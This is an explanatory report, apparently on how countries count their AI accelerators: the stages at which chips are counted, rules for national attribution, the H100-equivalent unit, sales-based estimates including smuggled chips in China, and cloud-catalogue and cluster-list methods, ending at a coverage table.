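# How countries count their AI chips, and why shortage and idle capacity can exist together

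## What counting a country's AI chips involves

AI chips are the processors that companies, universities and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Ministries use the number of chips in a country to set budgets, trade officials use it to write export rules, and people who want to oversee AI hope that knowing where the chips are will help them do so. But for most countries, nobody has made a full count. The available totals come from sales estimates, adding up announcements, or incomplete lists of data centres.

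A country can be short of AI chips while others it owns sit unused, and its government may be unable to put a total on either. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. But Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, in storage in Hong Kong. They were awaiting shipment to mainland China, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, and chips in storage do no computing. An analyst could therefore defend including all 600,000 in China's total or none of them.

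Counting a country's AI chips means counting its AI accelerators, which are chips built or used mainly for training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images. Google designs its own kind, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. All of them do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so operators connect thousands of accelerators through a fast network into a cluster that works on one task. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute".

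Governments want to count AI chips for different reasons, which call for different information. Many had written national AI strategies without fully checking whether they had the computing power to carry them out, the OECD found in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). Their planners need to know how much capacity their own researchers and firms can access. American officials who enforce export controls want to know where particular chips physically are, because large-scale smuggling undermines those controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Compute governance is the use of control over chips, or of information about them, to steer how AI is developed and used. Its advocates care most about who can bring enough chips together to train a very powerful model.

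### Six stages from announcement to work

A chip passes through six stages on its way to doing anything useful, and people quote totals from all of them.

1. *Announced.* A company or a government has said publicly that it will install the chips. No contract need exist.
2. *Ordered.* A buyer has committed to a purchase.
3. *Delivered.* The supplier has handed the chips over. They may still be in a crate, or at the factory that builds them into servers.
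4. *In service.* The operator has installed the chips and switched on the power.
5. *Allocated.* The operator has assigned the chips to a user or a job.
6. *Busy.* The chips are computing.

Suppose a government announces 100,000 chips. Buyers have ordered 60,000, and suppliers have delivered 40,000. Of those delivered, 25,000 have power, 20,000 are allocated to users, and 9,000 are computing at a given moment. Each figure is a correct answer to how many AI chips the country has, and the largest is about eleven times the smallest.

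Idle capacity consists of chips that exist but are not computing, and the remedy depends on the stage at which they stopped. Chips in a warehouse need a building, electricity or a permit. Chips in service without a user need customers, or a price that customers will pay. Allocated chips may sit idle because a team has reserved them for next week, or because its software feeds them data too slowly, and meanwhile nobody else can use them. A data centre can therefore refuse applicants on the same day that many of its chips are idle.

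Published totals often mix chips at different stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database aims to count chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Its companion database of chip owners mostly counts chips when a vendor such as Nvidia books the revenue. Epoch AI explains that the hardware may have reached only a server assembler by then, and that installation can take weeks or months after final delivery. For a few owners, such as the AI company xAI, the database instead uses the capacity of running data centres, so its total includes some chips at the delivered stage and some in service.

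The lag between delivery and service matters because the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, if chips take three months to enter service after delivery, only about four fifths of the computing power delivered is in service. The missing fifth is as large as many of the disagreements about national totals, even though no chips have been lost or hidden.

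Analysts can count planned systems separately from existing ones. In its charts of AI clusters, the Federal Reserve (2026) put existing systems in one panel and planned expansion up to 2030 in another. It left China out of the second panel because it had too little information on Chinese projects, and it described the Chinese figures in the first as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Comparing American plans with existing Chinese systems would mean comparing the first stage with the fourth.

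### Three rules for what is national

A count also needs a rule for which chips belong to the country. Three rules are in use, which count the chips located in the country, the chips its firms own, or the chips people in the country use, wherever those chips are. The rules can give different totals because of cloud computing, in which a company rents out machines over the internet. A chip can be located in one country, owned by a firm from another, and used by people in a third.

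Take two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, with 58,000 accelerators between them, all of one model and all in service.

| Chips | Where they stand | Who owns them | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Norland | Sudland cloud company | Firms in Sudland |
| 10,000 | Norland | Sudland cloud company | Firms in Norland |
| 5,000 | Norland | Norland university | The same university |
| 15,000 | Sudland | Norland company | Firms in Sudland |
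| 8,000 | Sudland | Sudland cloud company | Firms in Norland |

Norland has 35,000 chips by location, 20,000 by ownership and 23,000 by use. Only the university's 5,000 chips are included in all three counts. A Norland minister who wants to sound strong will quote the count by location, and one who wants a bigger budget for domestic industry will quote the count by ownership.

The problem gets worse when countries add or compare their results. If Norland counts by ownership and Sudland by location, Norland reports 20,000 chips and Sudland 23,000, for a total of 43,000. That total double-counts the 15,000 chips that the Norland company keeps in Sudland and omits the 30,000 that the Sudland company keeps in Norland.

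In real economies, too, the positions a country's companies hold in the AI supply chain can differ from the activities on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the two separately across the whole chain, from minerals to models. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions and Swiss territory to one, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone establishes government control. This caution applies especially to chips, because a state can inspect or tax a data centre on its land without having any say in who rents the machines inside.

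Epoch AI has a separate database for each rule. *Geopolitics of AI* summarises its customs-based estimates, which place 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. The 72 and 71 per cent figures are close by coincidence. American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad, and many chips in the United States belong to other owners.

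Use is the hardest of the three to observe, and for some purposes it matters most. When an AI developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, so a count by ownership almost entirely omits two of the world's leading developers. China's total likewise leaves out any computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes. An official who wants to know what Chinese developers can train needs to count that rented power. Epoch AI began to publish estimates of use only in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and that database covers five developers, not countries.

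Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their own national interest. These projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies, not states, appear to own most of the chips in them, according to Epoch AI.

### One unit for unlike chips

Once the stage and the rule are fixed, adding chips together still assumes that one chip is as good as another. Supercomputers show how far that can mislead. The OECD took the November 2022 edition of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest scientific machines, and compared countries in two ways. By number of machines China led with 32 per cent, ahead of the United States with 25. By total measured speed the United States had 44 per cent and China 11. (Owners enter their machines voluntarily, so neither pair of figures is a census.)

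For accelerators a common remedy is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024, and the unit expresses every other chip as a number of H100s with the same rated speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of the H100)

The rated speed is the maximum in the maker's specification. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now widely use to run models and, at the major laboratories, to train them. It also uses the "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheets often print the speed with skipping, which is twice as high, so it is worth checking which figure a published total uses.

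Nvidia rates the A100, its leading chip of 2020, at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The H100 in its main server version reaches about 1,979 trillion, and the newer B200 about 4,500 trillion. The conversion then runs as follows:

- 10,000 A100s: 10,000 × (624 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 3,150 H100-equivalents
- 10,000 B200s: 10,000 × (4,500 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 22,700 H100-equivalents

Two countries could each report 10,000 Nvidia GPUs while one had seven times the rated computing power of the other. Using 8-bit numbers for the comparison hardly affects the result, because most chips run roughly half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. The same calculation applies to chips from other makers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent.

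Rated speed describes how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but an accelerator spends much of its time on other things, such as fetching numbers from memory. A chip that answers users' questions often has to wait for memory before it can calculate. Chips also differ in how much memory they carry, how fast they can read it and how stable their software is, so Epoch AI calls the conversions to H100-equivalents approximate and considers them most accurate for training. In the year when computing capacity by rated speed grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold on Epoch AI's index of how chips perform at that work. A government that used H100-equivalents to plan AI services for its population would have missed more than half of that growth.

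The unit also does not capture how chips are networked. The OECD points out that ten supercomputers that together match the speed of one large machine are not equivalent to it, because a workload cannot run across all of them. Similarly, accelerators spread over many small sites may work well for serving users or teaching students but be of little use for training a frontier model.

For some chips, even the rated speed is uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B, a leading Chinese accelerator, range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant. For its successor, the 910C, You and colleagues found no published 8-bit figure and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit figure. China's total in H100-equivalents therefore involves some guesswork about chip speed as well as about the number of chips.

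### The OECD's diagnosis

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, found in its 2023 blueprint that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for, national AI compute capacity". Keith Strier of Nvidia co-chaired the expert group behind the document with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Tamsin Heath of the British government. Nvidia gains when governments decide that they need more chips, which is a reason to read the blueprint's support for investment with some care, but the finding about data does not depend on that support.

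The OECD says a national plan should answer three questions: how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. A chip count directly helps answer the first. Comparing two countries works only if both have counted at the same stage, by the same rule and in the same unit. A count can't establish how much compute a country needs, because that depends on what its researchers and companies would do with more.

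One obstacle the blueprint lists is that many computers run both AI and other work, such as weather models, and few owners record the split. The OECD could find only partial figures. Google had reported that machine learning took less than 15 per cent of its energy use between 2019 and 2021. A large cloud provider, which would not let the OECD name it, estimated that AI made up 7 to 10 per cent of its business customers' spending on computing infrastructure. Counting accelerators instead of all computers greatly reduces this problem but does not remove it. The American supercomputer El Capitan contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips, a model that You and colleagues describe as designed for scientific computing over AI but include in their estimates of AI chip sales.

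A ministry that rents computing power from a cloud service at home may be using servers in another country. The OECD left each country to decide whether foreign-owned machines on its soil, or machines abroad, count as domestic. European countries also pool money and supercomputers through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC, which has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, but there is no agreed formula for deciding what part of a shared machine belongs to each member.

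Besides these problems of definition, the data are hard to get, because a handful of companies hold most of the information and some regard it as a trade secret. Many users could not supply it either, since only 27 per cent of respondents to an OECD survey said they measured their AI compute capacity.

The OECD wrote in an abstract dated February 2023 that no country had "data on" its AI compute, and in the text of June 2023 that no country had "sufficient data". Its web page for the blueprint still carries both versions. A later OECD working paper, written with researchers from Oxford University Innovation, offered a method to "help fill this gap", in the words of a summary reposted by The Living Library. The method covers AI compute that public cloud companies rent out, but not the machines that companies and laboratories keep for their own use. On an undated page about AI compute, the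 OECD describes its member countries as still studying how governments should assess what they need.

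## Estimates of the stock from chip sales

Few owners of accelerators publish how many they have, but the companies that sell them must report their revenue to shareholders. Dividing that revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate of the number sold. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese company Cambricon, uses related methods for the chips of Google, Amazon and Huawei, and adds up the results. Its total is the most complete public estimate of the world's stock. The method works fairly well for the world as a whole and is usable for large firms, but it gives no figure for most countries.

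### From revenue to chips

Nvidia matters most, because Epoch AI estimates that its chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Every quarter, Nvidia reports revenue from AI chips and servers separately from revenue from the networking equipment that links them. Epoch AI takes the chip and server revenue, subtracts a small share for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. It then converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

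The table shows this calculation for Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and the H200) in the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025. The margin of five percentage points around the 80 per cent is an assumption for the example, and the other inputs are from Epoch AI.

| Input | Fewest chips | Middle | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI chips and servers | $102.3 billion | $102.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
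| Share that is hardware | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of that from Hopper chips | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Average price per chip | $32,000 | $28,200 | $25,000 |
| Hopper chips sold | 2.3 million | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |

The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so 2.8 million chips are also about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The outer columns assume that every error goes in the same direction, which is unlikely. Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. It publishes the median and the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of the results. If the errors in the table are independent, the range narrows to about 2.4 to 3.2 million. Epoch AI's own figure for Hopper sales in 2024 is about 2.7 million.

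Price is the least certain input. Large customers get discounts, and part of the revenue comes from complete servers, which contain other components. Press and analyst reports in 2024 put the price of an H100 at about $20,000 to $40,000, and for the same revenue, the lower price implies twice as many chips as the higher one.

Assigning the chips to owners adds more error. Nvidia reports that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated each company's part. Epoch AI combines these estimates and checks them against what the companies say they spend on buildings and equipment. It estimates Meta's share for 2024 at about 11 per cent, or 310,000 of the 2.8 million Hopper chips. But the evidence on that share runs from roughly 9.5 to 12.5 per cent, and including this uncertainty widens the range to about 250,000 to 375,000. Meta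 announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year, but never confirmed whether it did. The research firm Omdia put Meta's purchases at 224,000, so the sources differ by about half even for one of the best-documented buyers in the world.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the whole calculation late in 2025, when he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips and six million of the newer Blackwells outside China by October. He counted the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell separately, so the six million amounted to three million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 per cent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 per cent too few. The two errors partly cancel in H100-equivalents, leaving the model's total about 7 per cent too low.

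### Chips that their designers keep

Google and Amazon mostly keep the accelerators they design instead of selling them, so there is no market price for converting spending into a number of chips. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of it to TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated cost of making the chip. If Broadcom keeps 60 per cent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50 to 65 per cent plausible, and the same spending buys over 40 per cent more chips at the low end of that range than at the high end.

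In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the stock of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It started from satellite images of two large data centres and Amazon's statements about them, then scaled up using a guess at the share of Amazon's total held at those sites. On 5 February Amazon announced that "1.4 million chips" had landed. The estimate was 1.8 times that figure, an excess of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 5 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI had just published. A model using only the data centre evidence still gives 1.9 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which puts Amazon's figure near the bottom of the range. Amazon's figure is itself ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or running.

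### The world total and the delay before chips run

In January 2026, the first release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. By May, Epoch AI estimated the stock at the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Most of the increase is due to the figures covering different dates. The Nvidia revenue data behind the January figure ran only to October 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of September was about 16 million.

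These are totals of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also estimates that 16 million of the 20 million were running. That figure is the sales total from one quarter earlier, not an observed count, and it assumes that a chip takes three months to start running. With a delay of two quarters, the estimate falls to about 12 million.

There is little evidence on how long the delay between sale and installation lasts. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months from delivery, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. But Nvidia may book the sale before that delivery, when a server assembler takes the chips, and the TPU figures start even earlier, when Broadcom has made the chips. Both would make the delay longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips that Nvidia and other makers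 hold unsold, which would make it shorter. Three months may be a fair average for the world but far too short for a country where a data centre is waiting for power or, as in Hong Kong, chips are sitting in storage.

Epoch AI's total for mid-2025 was about 12 million H100-equivalents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates 2.6-fold yearly growth, which implies that the world had bought around 31 million by mid-2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs equal two million H100s, or about a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

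### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some other estimates are just above 60 per cent because they are from an earlier date, and others may be lower because they cover different firms. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents but has no cloud business, so a count of large cloud companies that excludes it gives about 60 per cent for the remaining four. Nvidia's category of "large cloud service providers" also appears to exclude Meta. The "over 60 per cent" figure for Nvidia is the share of computing power that comes from its chips, whoever owns them.

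Epoch AI needs different evidence to estimate who uses the chips. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing that capacity by the power each type of chip needs gives an estimate of OpenAI's computing power. The other developers have disclosed less, so Epoch AI also uses financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own observations of data centres. Its September 2026 estimates for December 2025 were as follows.

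| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it mostly used its own two data centres in Memphis, which outsiders can study. The top of Google DeepMind's range is two and a half times the bottom. Google's purchases are fairly well documented, but outsiders can't see how it divides the chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and services such as search. A government that tried to estimate national chip use from national ownership would have the same problem with every cloud company on its territory.

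The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38 per cent of the world's AI computing power in operation if chips take one quarter to start running, and 51 per cent if they take two. Nobody has measured this delay across the industry, so it is unclear whether the five developers use most of that computing power.

### Why the method stops short of countries

Nvidia's accounts can help identify who bought its chips, but not where they are installed. The buyer may install them abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership data excludes location. Epoch AI's separate list of large data centres gives locations but covers a minority of the stock. If a firm later sells its used chips to a buyer abroad, the estimate stays the same because the maker's revenue does not change.

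A government also can't find its country's share by subtracting the known owners' chips from the world total. The five American firms and all Chinese customers together own about 76 per cent of that total. All other owners, including many American ones, hold just under five million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of their holdings. If a country has 50,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one per cent of the world's 20 million, an error of 5 per cent in the world total would be one million, or twenty times the country's stock.

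Epoch AI's estimates by location, released on 27 October 2026 as the AI Chip Imports explorer, come from customs records, with China's own production added to its imports. Unlike sales records, customs records follow goods across borders, but they are only as good as the declarations. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst using Malaysian records would count more than $3 billion of servers in Malaysia, one using Chinese records would count them in China, and a table that used each country's own figures would count them twice.

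### China, with and without smuggled chips

The sales method does give a rough national figure for China, because of export controls. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the American limits (the A800, the H800 and later the H20), so revenue from those models came largely from Chinese customers. Epoch AI adds Huawei's chips and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The share had been falling.

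The choice of unit makes a large difference. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or some 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each, but these amount to only around 220,000 H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing power by region, uses the same ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, and puts China's share at about 11 per cent. Chips in China evidently do less computing per watt.

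Huawei's production is uncertain too. Epoch AI takes its figures from outside analysts, who roughly agree on 2024 but disagree widely on 2025. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have meant only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would explain some of the gap.

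Smuggling is probably the largest source of error. The ownership data exclude it, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips don't raise the world total, because their makers sold them to somebody and Epoch AI has already counted them under another owner. They only raise China's part of it:

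| Smuggled, H100-equivalents | China's total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 14% |

The total nearly doubles between the second row and the last, even though the table treats the figure for Huawei as exact.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. One starts from a database of indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. These chips total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's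 sites. Nobody has publicly established where the missing 50,000 went, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations in the database.

Epoch AI discounts the total for accusations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. If investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggled chips, the true number is 1.25 times the number detected, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is ten times. Epoch AI's middle value of 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are reasonable comparisons, but nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

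The other method uses sales within China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the evidence on diverted chips.

The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the same cases appear on both sides. Epoch AI also merged the results by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the final range without adding evidence. Outside estimates are not fully independent either. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed that think tank's model of the dealers.

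Researchers can document the routes better than the quantities. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The customs-based estimate of about 10 per cent for China is close to the 9 per cent in the table. This may not be a coincidence, since some smuggled servers appear in Chinese import records, as the Malaysian case suggests, but the two figures cover different periods. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers, and expresses the hope that the American government keeps a credible secret estimate.

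### How fast a count goes out of date

Even a perfect count would not stay accurate for long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates. That figure describes new sales, but when sales keep growing at a steady rate the total stock ends up growing at the same rate, and Li's 2.6-fold for the stock fits. The part of today's stock that an old count still covers is then

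share covered = 1 ÷ (yearly growth)^(years since the count)

A country may grow faster or slower than the world, so the table includes two other rates.

| Yearly growth | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 90% | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 2.5-fold (world) | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 4-fold | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

If a country's stock of chips grows at the world's rate, a count of it falls 10 per cent short after about six weeks. A ministry that spends a year collecting and checking returns from data centres would publish a figure that covers two fifths of the chips in place on the day of publication. It could update the figure with a growth rate, but the result would again be an estimate from sales, with the count as its starting point.

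The growth rate changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. By July 2026, Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin. Counts of chips also go out of date more slowly than counts of computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled, while the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent.

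Sales records don't show when old chips go out of use. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years. Retirements hardly affect the world total yet, because with growth of 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old hold under 3 per cent of the computing power ever sold. They matter more for a country that bought early and then stopped. If its universities bought 10,000 A100s in 2022 and nothing since, its sales total will still include all 10,000 in 2028, even if the universities have scrapped every one.

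## Counts from cloud catalogues and lists of data centres

Sales records give a fair idea of how many accelerators the world has, but not of where they are installed. To find out where, some researchers look up which chips cloud companies offer for rent in each country, while others list known clusters or measure data centres from satellite images. The catalogues cover many countries but contain no quantities. The lists and images provide quantities mainly for very large sites, most of which are in the United States.

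### Which chips the cloud companies offer, and where

Customers who rent accelerators in the cloud must choose a location, so cloud companies publish their locations and the types of chip available at each. They group their data centres into cloud regions, each named after a nearby city. A region contains one or more availability zones, the smallest location units that customers see.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), used these catalogues to make the first world map of GPUs for rent. In October 2023 they checked the websites of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and noted which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. But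 eight of the nine regions with the H100, the most powerful of the five chips, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues called the 17 countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because those chips are suited to training models. They called another 13 countries, which had only the V100, the "Compute South". The V100 is a 2017 chip that is more useful for running finished models. All other countries, including 21 of the OECD's 38 members, were "Compute Desert".

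The OECD then adopted the approach. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still counted regions. It covered nine companies with over 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. An Oxford census of nine companies, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, added the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six. It found 225 regions. The 132 that offered AI accelerators were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 such regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

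China's number had fallen by five since 2023. In South America, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a region with GPUs in the earlier census, but only Brazil had one in the later census. These declines do not show that anyone removed chips, because the two censuses covered different companies and used different lists of chips.

The OECD's website now uses an automated version with a smaller unit, the availability zone. A program queries the interfaces that cloud companies provide for customers' software, lists every zone, and records the GPU models on offer in each. It covers seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Exoscale. It does not cover Hetzner or OVHcloud, which the Oxford census included. The OECD plans to add other companies, such as Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle.

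The OECD sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, adapt existing ones (fine-tuning) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI. Each zone is assigned the tier of its best chip.

### Eight chips or eighty thousand

Take Norland and Sudland again, with new numbers.

| Zone | Accelerators | Grade |
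|---|---|---|
| Norland 1 | 8 H100s | Tier 1 |
| Norland 2 | 8 H100s | Tier 1 |
| Norland 3 | None | No GPU |
| Sudland 1 | 80,000 H100s | Tier 1 |

Norland has twice as many Tier 1 zones as Sudland, but only 16 chips to Sudland's 80,000. The OECD also publishes the share of a country's zones in each tier. The Tier 1 share would be 67 per cent for Norland and 100 per cent for Sudland. If the cloud company closed Norland's third zone, Norland's share would rise to 100 per cent without any new chips. If Sudland doubled its stock of chips, neither its number of Tier 1 zones nor its share would change.

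Tier 1 is also broad. It includes both the A100 and the B200, which is about seven times as fast, so even zones with equal numbers of Tier 1 chips could differ greatly in computing power.

The OECD acknowledges that finding a GPU model in a zone "does not quantify the number of GPUs deployed". Cloud companies treat those numbers as highly confidential. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them at hyperscalers, and none could or would give a figure. They generally agreed that an American region probably has more of any given chip than a region elsewhere, so a map of regions is likely to understate the American lead. They also said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, so a catalogue entry shows that a region has some GPUs but not whether a new customer could get one.

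The number of chips in a country, and not only their presence, matters for regulating AI developers. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a government can enforce compliance if the infrastructure is on its territory, and his study suggests that countries in the Compute North could require audits before training begins. But the same study notes that developers can usually send training work to American regions with little loss of performance. If a country with only a handful of A100s required an audit, a developer who disliked it could easily go elsewhere.

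Catalogues also leave out every chip that is not for rent. The 2023 census found no GPUs in Finland's only cloud region, which put Finland in the Compute Desert. Yet LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has 11,912 AMD GPUs. China also had chips that catalogues missed. No company offered H100s there, but smugglers had brought some in. One expert argued that these were probably in private clusters, since a public cloud company that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia.

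### Clusters that somebody has written about

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for quantities instead. They searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in every 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, and also searched by country. They used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible clusters from the more than 20,000 pages they found, then checked these by hand and added systems from the Top500, papers on AI models and other lists. Their analysis used 470 clusters, each of which had at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the leading cluster at the time it started. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

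The clusters running in March 2025 added up to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. A single entry can change these totals substantially. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, accounted for nearly a quarter of the American total.

To estimate how much they had missed, Pilz and colleagues compared the list with outside estimates of how many chips existed.

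| Chips | In the list | Outside estimate | Share in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 18–33% |
| Google's TPUs | 95,000 | over 4 million | under 3% |
| Meta's H100s | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
| Google's H100s | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | 0 | 180,000 | 0% |
| All types | 1.2 million | 9.6–13.1 million | 9–13% |

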